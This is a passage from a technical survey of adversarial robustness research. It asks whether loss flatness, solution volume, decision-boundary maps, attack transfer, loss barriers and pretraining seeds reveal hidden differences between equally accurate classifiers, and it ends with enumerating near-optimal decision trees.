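Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors make the network flatter. Scaling these weights doesn't change which class has the highest score, so every version has the same clean accuracy and decision boundary, although the clean loss differs. With a factor of 50, the loss on an example image stayed almost constant at first as the attack proceeded, then rose sharply, but the label changed at the same place as in the less flat versions.

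Within a single network, flatness was more informative. Where the loss was flatter at an image, it stayed stable over a wider region around that image, but not wide enough to prevent adversarial inputs. Attacks also tended to end in flat regions. Under an attack with a limit of 8/255, relative sharpness rose until the image reached the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero on the other side, where the network was confidently wrong.

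Walter and colleagues also used relative sharpness to derive a limit on how much the loss can rise when an input changes. The limit has one term proportional to κ and the square of the change, and another proportional to its cube. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) showed that this limit fails. When training minimises the average loss, the derivatives of the losses on different examples cancel out, but each can still be far from zero. A small change to one input can then raise its loss in direct proportion to the change, which is far more than the squared and cubed terms allow.

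Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at x = 1, two labeled 1 and one labeled 0. The best classifier gives the label 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving an example labeled 1 from x = 1 to x = 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the formula's upper limit of 0.000011.

The missing term matters in trained networks too. Opazo changed the features of 2,048 test images in five CIFAR-10 ResNets, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. If the loss may rise by 0.1, the distance calculated from curvature alone was too large for 24% of the combinations of network and image. Restoring the missing term gives a valid limit:

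rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖ + D² ‖d‖² / 8

Here d is the change to the features, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and D is the largest distance between the last-layer weights of any two classes. To turn this into a guarantee for images, you also need to know how fast the features can change with the image, which is the hard part in a deep network.

The formula for κ has a second flaw. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make κ arbitrarily large. In five ordinary ResNets, the flaw inflated κ by only 10% to 12% at the start of Opazo's test, so it is the smaller problem in practice. Opazo didn't rank networks by robustness or match them on clean loss. Opazo refutes a guarantee, but flatness and robustness could still be correlated.

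### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat solutions during training. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, point out how closely its objective resembles that of adversarial training:

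- SAM minimises the largest value of L(w + Δ; x) over weight changes Δ of length at most ρ.
- Adversarial training minimises the largest value of L(w; x + δ) over input changes δ of size at most ε.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a network that tolerates changes to its weights should also tolerate changes to its input. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing the weights by Δ adds Δx to the layer's output, and changing the input by δ adds Wδ.

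SAM resembles adversarial training less closely than it appears to. In a linear classifier, the worst weight change of size ρ lowers the score by ρ‖x‖, while the worst Euclidean input change of size ε lowers it by ε‖w‖. Only the second amount depends on the weights, so adversarial training penalises the weight vector (5, 0, 500) much more than (5, 0, 0), while SAM penalises both equally.

Zhang and colleagues do prove a link for linear classifiers on a version of Tsipras and colleagues' data source, which has one strong feature and many weak ones of mean η. Adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the strong feature by η/(η − ε), and SAM multiplies it by roughly 1 + 2ρ²/3 when ρ is small. With η = 0.03 and ε = 0.015, adversarial training doubles this weight, while SAM with ρ = 0.1 increases it by less than 1%.

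In experiments, SAM had a much larger effect. The table gives averages over three runs of a ResNet-18 variant. SAM used ρ = 0.4, and adversarial training limited perturbations to 8/255 in the maximum norm.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Maximum norm, 1/255 | Euclidean norm, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 93.9% | 17.4% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 94.5% | 37.9% | 31.7% |
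| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 94.7% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 76.5% | 13.3% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM | 78.7% | 29.5% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 58.3% | 55.0% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, SGD and SAM differ by 0.2 points in clean accuracy and by about 20 points under the Euclidean attack. Both trained on unaltered images, so this is strong evidence that ordinary data can lead to equally accurate networks with different robustness. The limits are small, though. They are an eighth of the usual limit for the maximum norm and a quarter of the usual Euclidean one. (The paper also gives two figures for SAM with ρ = 0.3 under the same Euclidean attack, 47.8% and 57.8%.)

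The size of the gain depended on the architecture. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points of robust accuracy to the ResNet-18 variant, 2.4 to a wide ResNet and 2.9 to a vision transformer. In a text classifier of film reviews, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy was 84.4% without SAM and 84.6% with it.

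### Does regularisation make solutions flatter?

SAM often doesn't produce flatter networks, so its gains don't support flatness as a predictor of robustness. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several forms of regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage a network from memorising its data. They used ten seeds per method, with the same starting weights and data order across methods. They measured relative sharpness and the Fisher–Rao norm, both designed to withstand rescaling.

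| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Penalty on large weights | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Rotated and cropped images | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Rotated and cropped images, with SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The sharpest networks did best on corrupted images. However, the corruptions were changes such as noise and compression, not adversarial perturbations, and the networks' clean accuracy ranged from 72% to 91%. Only the first two rows have nearly the same clean accuracy. In those rows, the penalty raised relative sharpness by about 70% without changing accuracy on corrupted images.

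Confidence may explain much of the table. The ordinary networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, so they could push the probabilities close to 1, where the loss is flat. Reaching that confidence is harder when the images keep changing.

In a simpler experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues did hold accuracy equal. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, and every network classified all training and test points correctly. Sharpness rose as the rings were moved closer together. This fits the link between relative sharpness and margin in linear classifiers, but the experiment varied the data rather than comparing different boundaries for the same data.

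Yoo and Yoon (2025) reached a more favourable view of flatness in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The flatness column below shows one of their three measures, which is based on the loss at nearby weights. Lower values mean a flatter solution.

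| Augmentation | Flatness measure | Corrupted images | Euclidean attack | Maximum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 69.5% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 84.8% | 29.3% | 0.4% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 80.4% | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 89.4% | 34.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 68.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| StyleAugment | 1.14 | 69.5% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

The network trained with PixMix was the flattest and the most robust to corruption and to the Euclidean attack. But the one trained with DeepAugment was flatter than the ordinarily trained network on two of the three measures and much less robust to that attack. Under the maximum-norm attack, the ordinarily trained network had the highest accuracy, although every network's accuracy was close to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix and PixMix again gave flatter solutions than ordinary training, but their accuracy under the Euclidean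 attack was 3.2 and 5.7 points lower. Yoo and Yoon don't report matching the networks on clean loss.

They also give a theorem that augmentation leads to flatter solutions, as long as it produces some images very close to the originals. The theorem compares the sharpest solution that fits the augmented data with the sharpest one that fits the original data, so we can't use it to determine which of two particular networks is flatter.

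Augmentation made CIFAR-10 networks sharper in one study and, in most cases, flatter in the other. The studies used different architectures, augmentations and measures, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Sharpness also did not predict which rules fine-tuned text models had learned. This is a reason to look instead at loss barriers, which are rises in loss along the straight line between two models' weights.

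### The flatness of the robust loss

Stutz and colleagues found a much stronger relation by measuring a different loss. Let R(w) be the robust loss, the average over test inputs of the highest loss that an attack finds within the perturbation limit. Their main measure is

average of R(w + ν) − R(w)

over ten random weight changes ν. Each change can be up to half as long as the weights of the layer it affects, so rescaling the layers makes no difference.

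The study tested ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training, at an input perturbation limit of 8/255. The average-case measure, which uses the average weight change, had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss. The correlation was only 0.54 for a measure that uses the worst weight change. The most robust group of networks had a mean robust accuracy of 45.7% and an average-case measure of 0.40, compared with 39.0% and 1.21 for the least robust group.

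Some networks departed from the trend. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat solutions, produced the flattest network in the main comparison, at 0.28, but that network's robust accuracy was 41.4%. A network trained on additional unlabelled images was slightly less flat, at 0.32, and reached 51.1%.

Stutz and colleagues trained all these networks against attacks and don't report that their clean losses matched. They say the flatness of the clean loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness, and they found no correlation between robustness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Calculating their own flatness measure requires attacking the inputs again after each weight change, so it isn't a quicker way to test robustness. It is more useful for explaining why adversarial training can go wrong. Late in training, the solution became sharper as robustness kept improving on the training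 images but the robust loss rose on test images.

### The volume of a solution

Sharpness describes the loss very close to the trained weights, while volume covers a larger region. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) define a network's local volume as the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution land in a region around the trained weights where networks behave almost identically. The region extends in a straight line in every direction until the predicted probabilities change by more than a set amount on average. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

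Their interest in volume comes from the hypothesis that training finds solutions that work on new data because those solutions take up more of the weight space. The method for estimating a volume is to pick k random directions uᵢ, search along each for the distance r(uᵢ) to the edge of the region, and calculate

volume ≈ (S / nk) Σᵢ r(uᵢ)ⁿ

where n is the number of weights and S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. This is the version for plain volume. For the probability, Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by how likely it is under the starting distribution.

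The power n causes the method's main bias. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 21,000 times as much to the volume. A few rare directions can therefore hold nearly all the volume, and a random sample usually misses them. The average over infinitely many samples would be correct, but a typical estimate can be too low by millions of orders of magnitude. A large overestimate is very unlikely, since the chance of being too high by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most one in 10ᵐ.

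Scherlis and Belrose reduce the bias by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from the running averages of squared derivatives that Adam keeps during training. This raises the estimates and brings them closer to the true volume, but the remaining error is still unknown. Comparing two networks this way assumes that the method underestimates both by similar amounts.

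### Poisoned solutions

To test the hypothesis, researchers deliberately produce networks that fit the training data but fail on new inputs. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, adding a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network had a smaller local volume than an ordinary one, even when they measured behaviour only on the clean training images, on which both networks performed well. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

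Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, poisoned networks by adding wrongly labelled examples to parts of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 500 random directions to measure the volume of the region where the loss on the correctly labelled examples stayed below 0.1. Poisoned solutions again had smaller volumes. The difference was noticeable once the wrongly labelled examples equalled about 3% of the original data, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10.

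But networks with small volumes can still generalize well. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on larger, correctly labelled datasets, then measured their volumes using the loss on only a small part of the data. These networks had smaller volumes than networks trained on that part alone, but were far more accurate on test images. Every added example constrains the weights further, whether or not its label is correct. Adversarial training adds constraints too, so a robust network might also have a small volume.

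Both poisoning experiments compare volume with performance on unaltered test inputs, so they provide no evidence that volume predicts adversarial robustness.

The two-point example is a reason to doubt that volume predicts robustness. Its three classifiers have very different margins, but they behave identically on the training source, so they lie in the same region of near-identical behaviour and have exactly the same local volume. To tell them apart by volume, you would have to measure behaviour on inputs that the training source never produces, such as ones with a nonzero third coordinate.

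## Does comparing models with one another reveal hidden differences?

Comparing models with one another can reveal differences that clean accuracy hides, but it doesn't show which model is more robust. In the two-point example, the classifiers (5, 0, 500) and (5, 0, −500) have the same loss and the same margin of about 0.01, so they are equally fragile. Yet the change that flips the + point for one classifier makes the other more confident. Two copies of (5, 0, 500) would show no difference in any comparison, but they would be just as fragile.

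Comparing raw weights is of little use, because different weights can compute the same function and training rarely returns to the same weights. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) found that, for a network trained on MNIST, shrinking a change to the starting conditions by ten orders of magnitude did not make the final weights more predictable. It is more useful to examine the labels two models give, the attacks that fool both, the loss at points between their weights, or their internal activations.

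### Counting disagreements

The simplest comparison counts the inputs that two models label differently. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define the variability of a training procedure as

V = probability that f(x) ≠ f′(x)

where f and f′ come from separate training runs and x is a random input from the data source. Measuring V requires no labels. The researchers trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten seeds per setting, and compared the copies on artificial images from a generator that imitates each dataset. Settings with a lower V had higher clean accuracy. V also fell as training continued and as the training set grew.

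Two models' error rates limit how often they can disagree, because at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. If each has an error rate of e, they disagree on at most 2e of the inputs. Two models with 95% accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from none to 10% of the inputs.

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but Lei and colleagues found that it also greatly increased V, so V does not measure fragility. The adversarially trained networks also had lower clean accuracy, which allowed them to disagree more.

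Two copies can disagree without having learned different rules. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on about 5% of the test images, but their mistakes were almost unrelated, which suggests that most of the disagreements were scattered over borderline images. If two models had learned different rules, they would disagree mostly on a recognisable kind of input, such as the misleading sentence pairs in HANS.

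### Maps of decision regions

Models may also disagree on inputs that lie between the test inputs, which a count of test-set disagreements can't detect. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) map this space by taking the plane through three images and recording the class that a network assigns to each of 2,500 points on it. Most of these points are blends of the three images. The reproducibility score of two networks is the share of points that both assign to the same class, averaged over 500 such planes.

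The table gives this score and then the clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their random seed. The last column adds SAM, a training method that favors flat solutions.

| Architecture | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% / 93.0% | 83.7% / 95.3% | 87.2% / 95.7% |
| VGG | 81.2% / 92.9% | 80.9% / 93.1% | 84.2% / 93.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% / 82.2% | 66.5% / 82.0% | 68.1% / 82.2% |
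| Vision transformer | 69.6% / 70.9% | 75.1% / 75.5% | 75.2% / 74.7% |

Two ResNet-18 copies trained with SGD disagree on about 16% of the points in the maps. Their accuracy is 95.3%, so they can disagree on at most 9.4% of the test images. The maps therefore show differences that the test set can't. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam, but their results show this for only two of the four architectures.

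Wider networks tended to be more reproducible, and the widest one tested had the highest score. The researchers then varied the number of filters in a ResNet-18, whose first layer normally has 64, and mislabeled a fifth of the training images. With about 10 filters, the network was only just large enough to fit the training data. Its test error peaked there, and its decision regions broke into many small fragments that changed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions, which stayed similar across runs. Without wrong labels, the decision regions changed little once the network had 4 filters.

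A map can miss differences that matter to an adversary. In the two-point example, every input from the training source has a third coordinate of zero, and so does every point on a plane through such inputs. The classifiers (5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 500) therefore have identical maps and a reproducibility score of 100%, but their margins are 1 and 0.01. A CIFAR-10 map likewise covers only two of the 3,072 directions available to an adversary.

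Choosing planes at random wouldn't help reveal differences between models. Somepalli and colleagues tried planes through images with shuffled pixels and found large, uniform regions. They also proved that a network whose output changes smoothly gives nearly the same output for almost all images of random pixels.

Evidence is mixed on whether reproducible boundaries are also robust. SAM had the highest reproducibility score for every architecture, and Zhang and colleagues found that it makes networks more robust to small attacks. But adversarial training adds far more robustness than SAM, and it made the copies disagree more in Lei and colleagues' experiments.

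### Attack transfer as a similarity score

Attacks search the directions that a map leaves out. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, attack each of two models and test the resulting images on the other. Their score is

SAT(A, B) = log max{ c, 100 × (p + q)/2 }

Here p is the share of images on which an attack made for A fools B, and q is the share on which an attack made for B fools A. Both shares are calculated only over images that both models classify correctly before the attack. The small constant c avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If every attack transfers in both directions, the score is log 100, or about 4.61.

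The researchers applied the score to 69 ImageNet architectures with clean accuracies between 79% and 83%, using a 50-step gradient attack with a limit of 8/255. They also compared copies of two architectures, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, that differed in their starting weights or how they were trained. The percentages in brackets are the average scores converted back into rates of transfer.

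| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as augmentation | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 architectures, the average score was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. Models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore have largely different vulnerabilities, but changing only the random seed makes little difference to them. This matters for any defence that switches between models to stop attacks from transferring. Of the 13 architectural features the researchers examined, the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, affected the score most.

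How similar two copies look depends on the perturbation limit. Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copies shared most of their weaknesses at 8/255 but far fewer at 1/255. Hwang and colleagues used only 8/255 for these comparisons, so their high scores for retrained copies don't rule out differences between individual copies at smaller limits.

A high score also requires both models to be fragile. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, an attack fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on about 38% of the images that the network normally classifies correctly. Comparing this network with itself would give a score of about 3.6, well below the 4.23 for two different ResNet-50 copies on ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training can break the assumptions behind the score.

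Averaging the two directions also hides some information. An attack on (5, 0, 0) that moves the first coordinate of the + point from 1 to slightly below 0 also fools (5, 0, 500), but an attack on (5, 0, 500) that moves only the third coordinate does not affect (5, 0, 0). Transfer in only one direction is a sign that the models differ in robustness, so it is better to report p and q separately, along with how often each attack fools its own model.

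The transfer rate is quicker to measure precisely than a map-based score. Hwang and colleagues repeatedly compared the same two ImageNet models using different samples of images. With about the same amount of computation, the transfer rate had a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for the map-based score.

### Do similar representations mean shared weaknesses?

A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of a network produces for an input. If two networks represent images similarly, we might expect an attack on one to work on the other. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested this on 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether pairs of images that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in the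 other's. A score of 1 means the pattern of closeness is the same in both. The layers can differ in size, and their units don't have to match.

The similarity of two networks' representations, measured by CKA, showed no consistent correlation with how well attacks transferred between them. The similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which made a relation harder to detect. Direct attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points across networks. Differences in representation therefore didn't correspond to large differences in fragility.

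A decision tree, which predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, did better for some attacks. It predicted 96% of the transfer rates to within one percentage point for targeted attacks that use no gradients, but about 3% for attacks that use gradients. However, Klause and Bunzel also gave the tree the number of layers in each network, which is often enough to identify the network. They split the pairs of networks at random, so the same networks appeared in both the training and test data. The tree could therefore have memorised which networks were easy to fool without learning anything from their similarity.

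The transfer rates are also odd. DeepFool, an attack that stops soon after it crosses the first network's boundary, transferred 92% of the time, more often than direct attacks succeeded. Such small changes should transfer less easily, so the study may have counted successes in an unusual way, and it is weak evidence in either direction.

### The loss between two models

Another comparison mixes the weights of two models and checks whether the mixtures still work. If the models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the height of the loss barrier between them is the largest value of

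L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

for α between 0 and 1. The first term is the loss of the mixture, and the bracket is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one model to the other.

A high barrier doesn't prove that two models behave differently. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute the score 5·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(−x), which equals 5x, with weights of √5 into and out of the first unit and −√5 into and out of the second. Swapping the units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero. On the points 1 and −1, the logistic loss is 0.0067 at both ends of the line between the two sets of weights and 0.69 in the middle. Researchers therefore often reorder one network's units to match the other's before drawing the line, a step called alignment.

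The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that two models behave alike, either. Every classifier on the line from (5, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 500) has the same loss, but the margin falls from 1 to 0.01. We therefore need experiments to find out whether barriers reveal anything useful.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured barriers between the 100 BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. They introduced the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models' weights. For example, if the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, the barrier height is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. But the convexity gap is 0.2, because the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 between the two low points.

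The copies formed two clusters, with small gaps within each cluster and larger ones between them. Juneja and colleagues found the clusters using only ordinary sentence pairs, then compared the models on HANS. They repeated this with 100 BERT copies trained to recognise duplicate questions on the website Quora, testing the copies on pairs with reordered words. The F1 score in the table combines the share of real duplicates a model finds with the share of its duplicate labels that are correct.

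| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs, accuracy | 84.4% ± 0.2 | 83.9% ± 0.2 |
| HANS pairs made of the same words, accuracy | 30.1% ± 11.0 | 9.6% ± 3.3 |
| Ordinary questions, F1 score | 0.879 ± 0.001 | 0.872 ± 0.002 |
| Questions with reordered words, F1 score | 0.436 ± 0.005 | 0.424 ± 0.004 |

A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did. Clusters based on the convexity gap had an absolute correlation of 0.65 with HANS accuracy, even when the researchers halved the sample of sentences, compared with 0.49 for clusters based on barrier height.

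The clusters also differed in ordinary accuracy, so the difference between them wasn't completely hidden. The half-point gap on ordinary sentence pairs is 2.5 times the larger cluster's standard deviation on those pairs, while the 20-point gap on HANS is 1.9 times its standard deviation there. On the Quora questions, the ordinary test separated the clusters more clearly than the misleading one did. Still, a half-point difference on ordinary pairs would give you no reason to expect a 20-point difference on HANS.

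There is some evidence that the clusters reflect different rules, not just different quality. Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on another part of HANS, which tests a shortcut based on grammatical phrases. Juneja and colleagues suggest that these models largely ignored grammar, which made them easily misled by shared words but less likely to use the grammatical shortcut.

Training longer usually didn't move a model out of its cluster. As fine-tuning on the Quora questions continued, models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes moved to the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. The researchers also found curved paths between the clusters on which the ordinary loss hardly changed but performance on HANS got worse. So some models with nearly the same loss do worse on HANS than the ones fine-tuning produced.

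Barriers may not be necessary to find the clusters. The Euclidean distance between two models' weights worked about as well, probably because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights, which keeps their units in the same order. Copies of RoBERTa had barriers of a similar size but no clear clusters.

### A small peak near each end

Research on image networks has mostly found that barriers shrink after alignment. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, looked more closely at the line between aligned networks. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, in 50 pairs, with 16 times the normal number of filters per network. Moving a network's weights a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. The same step without alignment lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and a step in a random direction made almost no difference.

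Kiss and colleagues found that moving one network towards another can lower the loss on test images as well as raise accuracy. This makes the convexity gap harder to interpret. If the loss dips near each end of the line between two networks and rises in the middle, the gap measures the rise from the dips and is larger than the barrier height. A small convexity gap may therefore be normal between two similar networks, and only a gap well above that level would suggest that they use different rules.

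Alignment is unreliable in networks of ordinary size. Kiss and colleagues still found large barriers after aligning networks of normal width and twice that width. Such a barrier could mean that the networks differ, or that the algorithm failed to match their units. For the BERT models, Juneja and colleagues tried to align the units within each attention head and found that the original order was already the best match, which makes it less likely that the models differ only in the order of their units.

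Kiss and colleagues didn't measure robustness, and their results don't show that a network adopts its partner's predictions. After the small step, a network's new correct answers matched its partner's only slightly more often than they matched an unrelated network's.

### Pretraining seeds and a new task

In text classifiers, the difference between clusters appeared after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, look for differences that already exist after pretraining but don't show up in the pretraining loss or an ordinary test. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities with real coordinates, divided into the Americas and the rest of the world, so that they knew what a good representation would look like. A small transformer learns from statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, but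 is never given their coordinates, so to do well it has to learn something like a map.

Yang and Park pretrained 278 copies of a model that differed only in their starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each copy on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came from the same one of two parts of the world. The test mixed cities from both parts, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

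The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. The researchers set a stricter threshold of 0.205, just above the best result from models whose pretraining data never linked the two parts of the world. Of the 278 copies, 216 did not exceed this threshold, and only 15 scored 0.30 or more. Median accuracy was 0.89 on examples like those used for fine-tuning, so most copies looked successful on an ordinary test.

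Small differences in loss don't explain the range. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the copies from the point where the loss on held-out data first reached 0.960 ± 0.005. Accuracy on the mixed test still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and the copies ranked in much the same order as at the end of pretraining.

The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. When the researchers fine-tuned each of 43 randomly chosen copies with ten seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in the results. They also combined the starting weights of ten copies with the data orders of the others. Reusing a good copy's starting weights or data order did not reliably produce another good copy.

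### Copying a representation

To test whether the representation causes the difference, Yang and Park changed the representation directly. In one experiment, they fed the cities' true coordinates into the network's layers during both pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 0.17 when they assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities, so the improvement required the correct geometry, not just an extra label for each city.

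They also copied the representation of a good model, the teacher, into a poor one. This means continuing to train the poor model on ordinary pretraining text while minimising

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the output of the fifth of the network's six layers. The researchers kept this term during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor models to match the teacher's predicted probabilities for the next piece of text.

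| Treatment before and during fine-tuning | First poor model | Second poor model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the outputs increased how often the models agreed on the most likely next character, from 81% to 83–84%, but it did not improve accuracy on the mixed test. Comparing outputs on ordinary text could therefore miss the property that matters for the new task.

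The poor models stayed far below 0.90 even after copying the representation, and copying worked well only if the researchers kept the copying term during fine-tuning. In a test with 29 teachers, the gain tracked how well a teacher learned the new task when a penalty discouraged it from changing its representation, but not the teacher's score after normal fine-tuning.

### Can a test find the good models in advance?

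A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Yang and Park gave each pretrained model examples of the new task and, without changing its weights, fitted a probe to predict the correct angle at the point where the model would have to answer. The 27 models with the best probe scores, a tenth of the total, included 7 of the 15 good ones. A random tenth would be expected to include one or two.

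The probe is informative but not reliable. Of the 27 models it selected, 7 were good, and it missed 8 other good ones. The tenth of models with the lowest pretraining loss contained 2 good ones, but with so few good models, the difference between 7 and 2 isn't statistically clear. General measures of a representation's shape, such as how many directions it uses, had almost no relation to the results. A tester therefore needs to know which task matters before choosing what to look for inside the model.

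Another test measures how well a model learns when fine-tuning can't easily change its representation. Yang and Park added a penalty for changing the fifth layer's output. Accuracy on examples like the training ones then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, whereas without the penalty it was high for nearly every model. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.51 to 0.67. This test needs no examples from the changed source, but it requires fine-tuning every candidate.

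Yang and Park partly confirmed the copying result in Pythia, a family of language models with ten publicly available pretraining seeds at each of two sizes. They taught the models which city each invented person lived in and which country each city was in. They then asked which country a person lived in, using only people for whom the models had never seen that question. For the worst of the ten smaller models, copying another seed's representation raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that only discouraged changes to the model's own representation reached 0.26. In the larger models, copying beat the corresponding control in 22 of 24 combinations of models and settings that used deep layers.

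The Pythia experiment is less direct evidence that the pretraining seed determines how a model generalises. The ten larger models scored between 0.30 and 0.54 after fine-tuning, but Yang and Park used only one fine-tuning seed for each, so some of that range could be due to chance. They chose teachers by their scores with the penalty on changing the representation, and one of the two larger teachers scored only 0.30 without the penalty. They also switched to deeper layers and weaker copying after earlier trials on the larger models failed.

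These experiments show that a hidden difference in representation can affect how a model learns a new task. None of them used adversarial inputs, so they don't show whether copying a representation also copies the teacher's robustness or its weak spots.

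## What is learned by listing or seeking out many near-optimal models?

Comparing trained copies shows whether those copies differ, but not which other models would have fitted the data equally well. For small decision trees, researchers can list nearly all of these models and test each one. In the lists tested so far, almost every tree was easy to attack, but an attack on one tree often failed on others. Nobody can list all the near-optimal neural networks for a task, so researchers deliberately train networks to differ. Both approaches prove that alternatives exist, but don't measure how often ordinary training finds them.

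### How a program lists every good tree

In these decision trees, each yes-or-no question is about one feature, and each series of answers ends at a leaf, which assigns a label. The usual objective to minimize is the number of training errors plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. The near-optimal set contains every tree, up to some maximum depth, whose objective value is within some tolerance, such as 3%, of the lowest.

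Checking trees one at a time is impractical. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees for only 20 features and a depth of four. The program TreeFARMS, introduced in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), uses bounds to avoid most of this work.

Suppose the best tree has a loss of 200, so a 3% tolerance allows a loss of up to 206. A possible first question divides the examples into two groups, and the losses of the two subtrees add up. If every possible subtree has a loss of at least 120 for the left group and at least 90 for the right, every tree that starts with this question has a loss of at least 210, and the program can discard them all without building any. If the minimum for the right group were 80, a left subtree could have a loss of up to 126, and the program would repeat the test on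 the left group with 126 as the limit.

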